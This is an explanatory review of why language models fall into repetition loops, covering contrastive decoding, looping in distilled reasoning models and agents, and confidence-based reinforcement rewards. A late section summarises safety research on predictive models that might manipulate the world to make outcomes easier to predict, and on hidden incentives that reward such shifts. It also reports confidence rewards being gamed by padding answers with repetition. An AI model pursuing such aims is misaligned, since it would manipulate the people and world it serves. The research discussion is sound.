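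The contrast, not the plausibility rule, is responsible for this improvement. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, the rule alone could not have removed the loops, because it never excludes the most likely token and so leaves greedy decoding unchanged. The effects of the rule and the contrast are easier to confuse in other applications. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined contrastive methods used to reduce invented details in models that answer questions about images. When the models sampled their answers, the plausibility rule by itself removed most alternatives and made sampling almost greedy, which improved accuracy and accounted for much of the apparent benefit. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) sets out a similar test with the rule but no contrast.

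### Is repetition really a weak model's fault?

The results seem to support the premise. Text quality was best when the expert was the largest model in a family and the amateur was the smallest. When Li and colleagues used the same model as both expert and amateur, the text was highly repetitive.

Li and colleagues' direct evidence about model size is mixed. Under greedy decoding, about 71% of four-token sequences were duplicates with GPT-2 XL and 40% with the much larger GPT-3, though the two models also differ in training data. Doubling the size of OPT from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters only reduced the duplicate rate on Wikipedia articles from 66.0% to 65.5%. Li and colleagues concluded that models make similar mistakes regardless of size.

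The scores they gave to existing texts are more revealing. One was a military biography stuck in a structural loop, in which the officer received one medal after another "for his actions in the Battle of the Bulge". The next table gives the average score per token for repetitive, human and sampled continuations of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | Log-probability under the expert | Contrastive score |
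|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Human | −3.20 | 0.62 |
| Sampled | −2.93 | 0.59 |

The contrast ranks human text first and repetitive text last, which is why the method works. But the score for repetitive text is still positive, so the expert gave it a higher probability than the amateur did, though by a smaller margin than for human text. This comparison is imperfect because in the main experiments the amateur saw only the last token of the prompt, which would lower its probabilities for text that depends on the prompt.

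Arithmetic accounts for some of the pattern. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the amateur gives a token 0.9, the token's score can be at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. If the amateur gives it 0.1, the score can be as high as 2.3. Contrastive decoding therefore gives a low score to anything the amateur predicts easily, including the ending of "unicorn" and the next word of a loop. Repetitive text would score badly even if strong and weak models were equally prone to repetition, as long as both gave it high probability. Strong models probably do give it high probability, since Yan and colleagues found that self-reinforcement was stronger in larger models.

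Li and colleagues also trained an amateur specifically to repeat. They collected the expert's repetitive beam-search output and trained a small add-on to GPT-2 to imitate it. With this amateur, duplicates in GPT-2 XL's Wikipedia text fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, and in its stories from 1.3% to 0.3%. They also point out that if the amateur is a table of the n-grams in the text so far, contrastive decoding becomes a form of n-gram blocking. Any amateur that predicts repetition well can therefore help prevent it, whatever caused the expert to repeat itself.

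But an amateur can predict repetition and still work poorly. When Li and colleagues used a model that predicts each word from the previous two as the amateur, the MAUVE score was only 0.73. On summarisation, where the most probable text is usually good, using a small trained amateur gave worse results than using no contrast.

### Size or training?

In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) applied a milder version to multi-step problems. They added half the difference between the expert's and the amateur's logits to the expert's logits. With LLaMA-65B as the expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, accuracy on the GSM8K school maths problems rose from 51.0% to 56.8%.

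Among 100 answers that O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand, most of the improvement under contrastive decoding came from fewer misunderstandings and missing steps, partly offset by more arithmetic mistakes. Excessive repetition was the main error in four answers under greedy decoding and three under contrastive decoding, so fewer loops do not explain the gain. The answers under contrastive decoding also copied fewer words from the question. Factual recall became slightly worse, with accuracy on a trivia test falling from 72.2% to 69.9%.

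Their comparison of different amateurs tests the premise more directly. Using a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model as the amateur reduced accuracy to 49.9%, while using the same model from a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. Both amateurs were the same size, so the useful contrast came from what a model learns later in training. In experiments with models of about 100 million parameters, *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) also reports that an early version of the expert was the best amateur and that the contrast worked better than the plausibility rule alone.

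These results fit Guan and Huang's claim that models learn simple repetitive patterns before more complex ones. If the claim is right, an early version of a model would be a good source of the patterns to subtract. Neither experiment tests this for repetition, since the first measured accuracy in mathematics and the second measured how useful the generated text was for training. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) assumes the original premise that smaller models are more prone to excessive repetition.

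Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offered another explanation, in which the method imitates a larger model. If a token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases, then two models are enough to draw the line and extend it. O'Brien and Lewis's formula goes half as far beyond the expert as the expert is beyond the amateur. For models with 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, this leads to

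65^1.5 / 1.5^0.5 ≈ 430 billion parameters.

On this account, contrastive decoding reduces repetition only if larger models repeat less. But the theorem requires the amateur's temperature to be above 1, and Li and colleagues used 0.5 for GPT-2 and 1 for OPT. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiments in which contrastive decoding removed loops.

This extrapolation can also produce errors. When clues in a question point to bees, both a small and a large model give "Bees" a high probability, but only the large one also gives "Invertebrates" an appreciable probability. The contrast then favours "Invertebrates", an error that Chang and colleagues call obvious blindness. The same behaviour suppresses loops, because the method penalises tokens that the small model gives a high probability, whether they are repeats or correct answers.

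More recent work uses the contrast for purposes unrelated to weakness or repetition. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses a model before post-training as the amateur and the same model after it as the expert, to isolate the ability to follow instructions. Contrastive decoding amplifies whatever distinguishes the two models, so its success with one pair doesn't identify a general cause of loops.

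### Which method writes better text?

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, using Li and colleagues' prompts and published outputs. Four raters read pairs of continuations for 150 prompts and chose the one in each pair that they thought a person was more likely to have written.

| Measure | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
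|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, contrastive search | 93.7% | 89.4% | 93.1% |
| Diversity, contrastive decoding | 91.6% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| MAUVE, contrastive search | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| MAUVE, contrastive decoding | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Raters who preferred contrastive search | 68.5% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| Raters who preferred contrastive decoding | 29.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

Contrastive decoding scored clearly higher on MAUVE than contrastive search, but people preferred contrastive search by about two to one. Nucleus sampling also had higher MAUVE scores than contrastive search in all three domains, although raters in Su and Collier's study preferred contrastive search. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences. Su helped invent contrastive search, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

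MAUVE and human ratings also measure different things. MAUVE compares sets of texts, so a method that produces good but rather similar texts would score lower, whereas a rater who sees one pair at a time would not notice the similarity. Su and Xu followed Li and colleagues in calculating MAUVE from only the first 128 tokens of outputs that could be twice as long, so repetition that began later would not affect the score.

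Su and Xu suggested judging texts by a balance of diversity and coherence, and measured coherence as a text's average log-probability under another model. This coherence score is a poor guide by itself, because loops are highly predictable and so score well. Greedy decoding got the best coherence score in every domain. On news it scored −0.47, compared with −1.39 for contrastive search and −2.16 for contrastive decoding.

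Contrastive decoding also left some repetition that raters could see. In one news story about military drones in Libya, successive sentences began with "The drones would", and the text kept returning to what the drones "could potentially carry". Contrastive search penalises resemblance to earlier text directly, whereas contrastive decoding penalises a repeated phrase only to the extent that the amateur gives it a higher probability than it gives the expert's other plausible options. That may be why the gap in diversity was largest for stories, where GPT-2 XL repeated itself most under greedy decoding.

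## Why do reasoning models still loop?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. The working includes checks, restatements and fresh starts, and loops are common. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 for its Qwen3 models when reasoning is on and warns "DO NOT use greedy decoding", because it can cause "endless repetitions". DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs", and uses 0.6 for R1 on its own website and app.

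Developers make many smaller reasoning models by distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on solutions written by a larger one (the teacher). Students are useful for studying loops because researchers can compare them with the teacher to see what they should have learned.

### Students loop more than their teachers

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer and no repetition penalty. They counted an answer as looping if any run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. The table gives some of the results for greedy decoding.

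| Model | Answers that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, greedy decoding would choose the same tokens for both models, and the student would also loop 4% of the time. The extra loops must come from errors in what the student learned. We can't tell from this how large the errors are, because greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first, and a tiny error can change that.

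Most of the models looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on the problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then repeated a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reached the length limit.

Reasoning models that weren't distilled can loop too. DeepSeek reports endless repetition in R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results) without first showing it worked solutions.

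### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways in which learning errors can cause loops. In the first, the teacher's working continues with the correct next step with probability 1 − *p* and goes back to something earlier with probability *p*. Going back is easy to learn because it takes much the same form every time. The correct step varies from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of *n* possible steps is the right one. Its average training loss is then

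−p log q(back) − (1 − p) × (1/n) × Σ log q(i),

where *q* is the student's probability and the sum runs over the *n* possible steps. The loss is lowest when the student gives *p* to going back and (1 − *p*)/*n* to each step forward. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, that is 0.3 for going back and 0.14 for each step forward. Greedy decoding goes back, reaches the same decision again, and goes back again. With only two possible steps, each would get 0.35 and greedy decoding would go forward.

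The student gives going back a probability of 0.3, as the teacher does, and going forward a total of 0.7. It therefore doesn't overestimate the probability of going back, although Pipis and colleagues call its behavior risk aversion. Greedy decoding ignores the total for going forward because it compares the probabilities of individual steps. If each step were a single token, the student would go back 30% of the time at temperature 1, 48% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2.

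A test of the idea used a transformer with 85 million parameters, trained on small mazes. Each maze has a start, a junction and five corridors, one of which ends at the goal. The prompt lists the connections between numbered points, and the model writes a walk. At each point, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3, so the only hard decision is which corridor to take at the junction.

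Under greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of the mazes, although picking a corridor at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the corridors were shorter, the right one was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

Sampling broke the loops in the harder mazes without correcting the probabilities behind them. In a version where the training walks sometimes took a wrong corridor, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at temperature 1. Its walks averaged 67.4 steps, 2.74 times the 24.6-step average of a perfect learner.

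### Small errors that recur

The second mechanism can operate without a hard decision. In another set of training walks, the walker picks one of the five corridors at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each corridor a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but its small errors persisted. The corridor it ranked first at one visit to the junction was also first at the next visit 80% of the time.

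With greedy decoding, the model therefore kept going down the same corridor. It visited the most used corridor in each walk 11.8 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of the mazes. With sampling, accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's.

Self-reinforcement can't fully explain the persistence, because the model's second choice also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never picked it.

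A small change to the training walks removed the greedy loops. Pipis and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the probability of each corridor already visited and shared the difference equally among the unvisited ones. After one failed attempt, the corridor already tried has a probability of 0.1 and each of the others has 0.225, a gap large enough to outweigh the model's errors. Under greedy decoding, the new model never entered the same corridor twice and solved every maze. It learned this through ordinary next-token prediction, because the training text showed what to do after a failure.

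They also tested how a few loops in the training data affect a model. In the mazes with the hard junction, they replaced one walk in a thousand with one that only goes back and forth between the start and the junction. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those walks it stayed near 0.3. In one version, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34. Rare loops in the training data can therefore produce self-reinforcement in a real network, much as Bayes' rule predicts for an ideal one. In the mazes where small errors caused the loops, a similar effect required about one such walk in a hundred.

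These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues found a mistake in how they had handled padding tokens, so they retrained the maze models. Their main conclusions did not change.

There is less evidence from real reasoning. On an AIME problem about arranging twelve letters into two-letter words, the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue it greedily, five times each. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 8 and 32.

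This fits the first mechanism, since the student gave far too little probability to making progress. But it is a single example, and nobody knows how to count the *n* alternatives in a real argument. In another problem, the teacher also looped when it took over after the student was badly stuck, though it had recovered easily from an earlier point, so a confused context can apparently make the better model loop too.

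### Going in circles before the words repeat

The student in the alphabet problem repeated the same idea in different words before it began to repeat itself exactly. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in other models in *Circular Reasoning*. They sorted the sentences of each answer into 200 groups by the model's internal representation of them. Before an exact loop began, the text often cycled through the same few groups with new wording each time. Sentences also began unusually often with words such as "Wait" and "But". This would be expected if a model that can't find the next step keeps starting again, though the evidence is only correlational.

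Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles about liars. They distinguished loops of whole sentences from loops of digits. At a temperature of 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got into sentence loops on 36% of the problems, compared with 0.6% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without the long reasoning. Reasoning text contains many more restatements and fresh starts, so a student model trained on it has more chances to learn them as an easy step.

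The digit loops are harder to interpret because some may be correct answers. The test counts repeated digits as a loop once they run past 500 tokens. One of its sample problems is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros.

Duan and colleagues concluded that looping has no significant connection with model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But Duan and colleagues' figures are partly consistent with the earlier result. For the R1-Distill-Qwen models at a temperature of 0.6, the share of problems on which the model looped fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. For Qwen3, the total share stayed around 30% because sentence loops became rarer with size while digit loops became more common.

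A linear classifier can detect these loops from the network's internal state. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, trained one on the state at each paragraph break. Under greedy decoding, it identified repetitive paragraphs from a 7-billion-parameter student with 90% to 94% accuracy. They describe the models as "self-aware" when trapped in loops, but the result shows only that the internal state is different during a loop, which is to be expected because the text is so different.

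The classifier is still useful for shortening answers. When it flags two paragraphs in a row, the program cuts the text there and prompts the model to finish. On a set of difficult science questions, this shortened the student's greedy answers by 54%, while accuracy fell from 45% to 42%. At a temperature of 0.6, it shortened them by 14% and accuracy stayed the same.

Duan and colleagues tried to catch sentence loops before the exact repetition starts. Their detector adds up warning signs from one sentence to the next:

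S(now) = max(0, S(before) + x − r),

where *x* is a classifier's score for the latest sentence and *r* is the average score in normal text. It raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Depending on the model, it caught 64% to 76% of the loops in advance, on average 36 to 51 sentences before they began. But it also raised an alarm on 24% to 34% of answers that never looped, so the internal signs of circling are common in reasoning that ends normally.

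### What a higher temperature leaves unsolved

The next table shows how often three models looped on LoopBench as Duan and colleagues raised the temperature. With each increase, the researchers also loosened the top-k cutoff, and they used a mild repetition penalty throughout.

| Model | Type of loop | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Sentences | 61% | 45% | 4% |
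| | Digits | 31% | 17% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | Sentences | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| | Digits | 25% | 19% | 9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Sentences | 33% | 13% | 9% |
| | Digits | 20% | 28% | 39% |

At DeepSeek's recommended temperature of 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still fell into a sentence loop on nearly half of these problems. They trigger loops unusually often, and on AIME 2025 the same model looped on only 2 of 30 problems. Digit loops respond less consistently to temperature, and in Phi-4-reasoning they became more common as it rose.

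Temperature also affects how long loops last. Xie and colleagues found where sustained repetition began in each answer and measured the share of later paragraphs that were repetitive. For their 7-billion-parameter student, moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 reduced that share from 96% to 43% on the science questions and from 82% to 14% on AIME problems. This means the student often got out of a loop without help at the higher temperature.

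What the model writes instead depends on what it knows. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) created uncertainty by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", though the rings have only five. The models tended to give correct facts first, then invented ones, and then to repeat themselves. This order is partly automatic, since a list can't repeat an item before it has any, but it was far more consistent than a random order would be. Smaller models and models early in training repeated more and invented less.

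Pipis and colleagues' formula suggests a reason for this. Once a model runs out of facts it knows, it spreads the probability of a new item over many candidates, while an item already on the list can keep a fairly high probability.

When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature, Pythia-12B repeated itself less, but it invented more facts and gave fewer correct answers. Nucleus sampling had the same effect. If the first token of a correct fact has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling misses it nearly half the time. Users may be worse off as a result, because an invented fact is much harder to notice than a repeated one.

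In the mazes, by contrast, sampling could improve accuracy a lot, because the model could try another corridor after reaching a dead end. This worked only if the training walks included wrong turns. When they didn't, accuracy with sampling was no higher than the 20% expected from chance, because the model kept returning to the corridor it had picked first. Randomness seems to help most when a model can recognise a failed attempt and has learned to try something else.

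### Agents that repeat failed actions

An agent is a model that acts by writing calls to tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. The program that runs the model usually adds each call and its result to the context. If a call fails, the error message should make the model less likely to repeat the call.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The study compared the probability of a faulty call with that of three alternatives, including the correct one. On average, the faulty call's share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model had seen it fail. Under greedy decoding, the models produced that exact call in no cases before the attempt and in 19% of cases after the failure. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, while the other three models repeated the call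 in at most 3% of cases.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been received, and 83% of the increase remained. Most of the effect therefore comes from the text of the call being in the context, where the model can copy it, and little comes from misreading the error.

Telling the models not to repeat a failed call didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because greedy decoding from the same context produces the same call. LoopGuard's deletions worked much better, but they removed copies that were keeping a loop going, whereas deleting a failed attempt restores the context that led to it.

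The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and Gumaan cautions against extrapolating to much bigger ones. Still, larger agents do repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-3-Flash, when it planned one step at a time, made the same call with the same arguments more than once in 30% to 45% of tasks, often after a call had failed or returned nothing. The figure rose to 66.9% on one set of questions when the search tool returned only its top result. Planning further ahead reduced the usual rate to between 2% and 6%. These rates include tasks with only one repeated call, so they don't show how often the model looped endlessly.

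### How often do the leading models loop?

The best closed models in Duan and colleagues' study looped much less than the open ones, though the comparison isn't exact because the closed models ran on their default settings. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. Nearly all of these were digit loops, some of which may have been correct answers. Each model had sentence loops on only 2 of the 700 problems, and neither looped on AIME 2025 or on 200 graduate-level science questions.

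Some newer open models still seem to need protection from loops. PhilippeEiffel points out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that one part of the model page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for reasoning tasks with thinking mode off. On Nvidia's developer forum, a user complained in *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed* that the model kept rewriting files it had just finished and sometimes made the same tool call dozens of times. This is one user's experience, and the cause could be the software running the model or compression of its weights.

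The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies. Google's advice to keep Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1.0 suggests that at least one leading developer was still concerned about loops, but a warning about low temperatures is little evidence of how often a model loops at its normal setting.

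## Could prediction training teach a model to prefer predictable text?

If language models do prefer predictable text, the preference might come from pretraining, the stage in which they learn from human text. Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token, so the model might come to value accurate prediction for its own sake. It could then make its predictions more accurate by writing text that is easy to predict, such as a loop.

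### Where the idea comes from

Some AI safety researchers have described systems like this, but they were worried about effects on the world and were not trying to explain loops. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists the kinds of system that a language model might be internally. One is an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run, which might accept a poor prediction now to make later ones easier. Another is a plain predictor that makes each prediction as accurate as possible and ignores the later ones, which researchers call myopic.

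They are mainly concerned about a model whose predictions people read and act on. If a model forecasts that a share price will fall, traders who trust it will sell, and the price will fall. A model that valued accuracy would have a reason to favour forecasts that come true in this way. More generally, it would have a reason to make the world easier to predict, which could be dangerous because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, live humans are harder to predict than dead ones.

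Hubinger and colleagues come closest to discussing text generation in a footnote about chains of predictions, where each output becomes the next input. They suggest that a more agentic model might choose its early outputs to make the later ones easier to predict. Even a model that optimised only its current prediction might do this if it couldn't determine which step it was at, presumably because a general policy of writing easy text would help it at most steps. Ordinary text generation is a chain of this kind, but Hubinger and colleagues don't mention loops, and they say they are not assuming models will generally try to maximise accuracy.

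*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies active inference, a theory of the brain, to language models. In this theory, an animal can reduce its prediction errors either by revising its beliefs or by acting to make the world fit them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models already act, because their outputs affect readers, software and web pages, but that they mostly don't perceive the results. Feedback through training was slow in 2023, because developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year. If developers gave a model faster feedback, for example by training it continuously on its users' replies, it might develop a drive to change the world to match its predictions.

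That forecast concerns feedback from a model's actions into later training, so it does not explain why a model with fixed weights would loop within one answer. Kulveit and colleagues do note that a model's output becomes part of its own input, and compare this to a person who can't tell their own actions from outside influences. But they are discussing why models state falsehoods.

### The dark-room problem

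*Cultivating creativity* describes theories, like active inference, on which an animal picks the actions that lead to the least surprising sensations. A well-known objection is that these theories seem to imply that animals should find a dark room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, thinks the limited appeal of this plan shows that there is more to perception and action than reducing surprise. A repetition loop seems similar to the dark room, since repeated text is easy to predict.

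Defenders reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an input is in itself from how surprising it is to a particular animal, given its expectations. Some of these expectations are innate, such as an aversion to dehydration. Being shut in a dark room would greatly surprise most animals, though *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* observes that it might not surprise a bat.

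The same reply doesn't work for language models. A model trained on human text expects variety, but repeating the last sentence is still far less surprising than writing any typical new one, even though human text almost always continues with a new sentence. In Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia collection, 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before, so a repeat has a surprisal of 8.5 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At the perplexity of 12.38 that Holtzman and colleagues measured for human text, a new sentence of ten tokens has a surprisal of about 25 nats. The two figures come from different collections, but the gap is large.

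The same is true of 100 heads from the biased coin. A model that aimed to write text resembling human text as a whole would repeat itself about as rarely as people do, while one that aimed to minimise the surprisal of its own text would start looping almost at once. The reply to the dark-room objection therefore doesn't rule out a preference for predictable text.

### What pretraining rewards

A better objection to the hypothesis comes from the way pretraining works. Suppose that at some point 60% of human texts continue with A and 40% with B. The 20 tokens after A are hard to predict, with an average loss of 2.5 nats each, and the 20 tokens after B are easy, with an average loss of 0.5. One model gives B its true probability of 40%, while another gives it 90% because the text that follows B is easy to predict.

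| Average loss in nats | B at 40% | B at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| This token, in human text | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| The next 20 tokens, in human text | 34.00 | 34.00 |
| Total, in human text | 34.67 | 35.42 |
| Total, in text the model writes itself | 34.67 | 14.33 |

In pretraining the next token comes from the human text, so the model has to predict the hard passage after A 60% of the time, whatever probability it gave B. Giving B a probability of 0.9 instead of its true 0.4 raises the expected loss on that token by 0.75 nats and doesn't lower the loss on later tokens. The average push on B's logit is its true frequency minus its predicted probability, or 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so training would steadily remove the skew. Favouring B would lower the loss by about 20 nats on text that the model writes itself, but pretraining never measures the loss on that text.

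Web pages written by earlier models don't change the argument much. Their text is already fixed when a new model trains on it, so the new model can't make it more predictable. It could learn to imitate loops on those pages, but it would then be learning repetition from the data.

### Could the preference arise anyway?

The argument shows that training doesn't reward a preference for predictable text, but such a preference could still arise, because training can instil aims that it doesn't directly reward. A model that valued long-run accuracy would have the same pretraining loss as a plain predictor, since it can't influence human text and so does best by predicting each token as accurately as it can. The two models would behave differently only when they wrote their own text.

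Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about predictions that affect the world. The training data contain no cases in which the model's own prediction changed the outcome, so training neither rewards nor penalizes the model for taking its influence into account.

They still think that a myopic predictor is a fairly likely result. Pretraining doesn't reward aims that reach beyond the current token, so a model would have to acquire them as an extra step. Predicting the next token is also a very simple goal to represent for a network that already has a good model of the world, so another goal is less likely to replace it. But a model has to predict people who plan ahead, so it probably contains machinery for planning. They think further training, particularly reinforcement learning, could repurpose that machinery for the model's own ends.

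To favour B only in its own text, a network would also have to detect from the context that the text is its own, because it computes the same probabilities from the same context whether or not it is being trained. This might be easy after several copies of a sentence, but by then self-reinforcement is enough to explain why the loop continues. How the loop starts is harder to explain, because the context at that point may be mostly a human prompt with a little ordinary text after it. If the network favoured easy continuations there, it would probably also do so on similar human text, and pretraining would correct it.

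### Do models prepare for later tokens?

Pretraining rewards one kind of looking ahead. Attention heads at later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier computation to reduce the later losses too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways the earlier computation could help later predictions. In pre-caching, the network computes something for later predictions that doesn't help the current one. With breadcrumbs, the computation that helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones.

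To separate the two, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model in the ordinary way and a myopic version in which the loss on later tokens could not change the computation at earlier positions. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats and the myopic one 3.40. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all scored 5.33, so breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token and also happen to help with later ones, accounted for nearly all the benefit of context.

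Wu and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy the ordinary model loses on the current token in order to predict later tokens better. They trained another network only on the current prediction, using the ordinary model's results from earlier positions. This network reached a loss of 3.26, a difference of about 0.02 nats per token. In the example with A and B, the difference was 0.75 nats at a single token.

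Models can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. In an artificial task where the network had to compute sines before it needed them, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003 at one setting, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching became more important in larger Pythia models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models looked only a few tokens ahead in one task and further ahead in another that required it.

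A model that pre-caches is preparing to predict tokens that somebody else has already written, so it isn't choosing easier text. The training signal can adjust the model's internal computations but not its choice of tokens, because the model doesn't choose any tokens in pretraining. A model that keeps track of what is coming would be better equipped to steer towards easy passages, but these experiments don't suggest that any model steers this way.

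### When a model's outputs affect its score

The situation changes when a system's outputs influence what it has to predict next. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the system's score, hidden if the training method can't detect it, and revealed if it can. A system may not pursue even a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

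In a very small test of whether a predictor would make its own task easier, the predictor has to guess two random numbers, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The best guess for each is therefore zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict. This bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now, but if the other number has a variance of 1, it lowers the expected loss at the next step by 1.

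Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this incentive, because each update depends only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the predictors often learned to make the bad guess. Their loss function hadn't changed, but selection favoured the copies with the lowest loss, which tended to be those that had made their own task easier.

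In a related test, the reward depended partly on the system's previous action. A simple reinforcement learning method favored the later benefit in three out of five runs, although its designers had set it to optimize only the immediate reward and there was no population to select from.

Pretraining on fixed text is safer than either of these cases because the incentive to produce predictable text is absent rather than hidden. The incentive could return if developers chose between models by how predictable the models' own writing was, but they would have little reason to do that.

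### Rewarding confidence

Some developers have more or less done this in training, though for a different reason. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, usually by whether they are correct, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the higher-scoring ones. Since 2025 researchers have also tried rewarding the model for its own confidence, which requires no answer key, on the theory that confident answers are more often right. Like sequence-level unlikelihood training, this method trains on text the model wrote, but it can reward predictable text instead of penalizing it.

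*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, using about 17,000 maths problems. In the table, *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and *V* is the number in the vocabulary.

| Reward | How to calculate it | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the *n* chosen tokens | Very short answers |
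| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the *n* chosen tokens | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy over the *n* positions | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Average of −log(V × P) over the whole vocabulary and all *n* positions | Gradual decline |
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |

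The first three failures follow from the formulas. Each extra token can only lower a product of probabilities, so the probability reward favours short answers, much as exact search favoured empty translations. An average doesn't have this bias, but the model can improve it by padding the answer. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an entropy of 1 nat each. If the model adds 900 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.05 nats each, the average falls from 1 to 0.145, and the reward rises even though the answer is no better.

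These rewards can work well for a while. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding low entropy alone improved reasoning, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that models fresh from pretraining responded more than models already tuned to follow instructions. When He and colleagues used majority voting to set the reward, their model at first matched or beat one trained on the correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Their most stable settings only delayed the decline to about 1,000 training steps.

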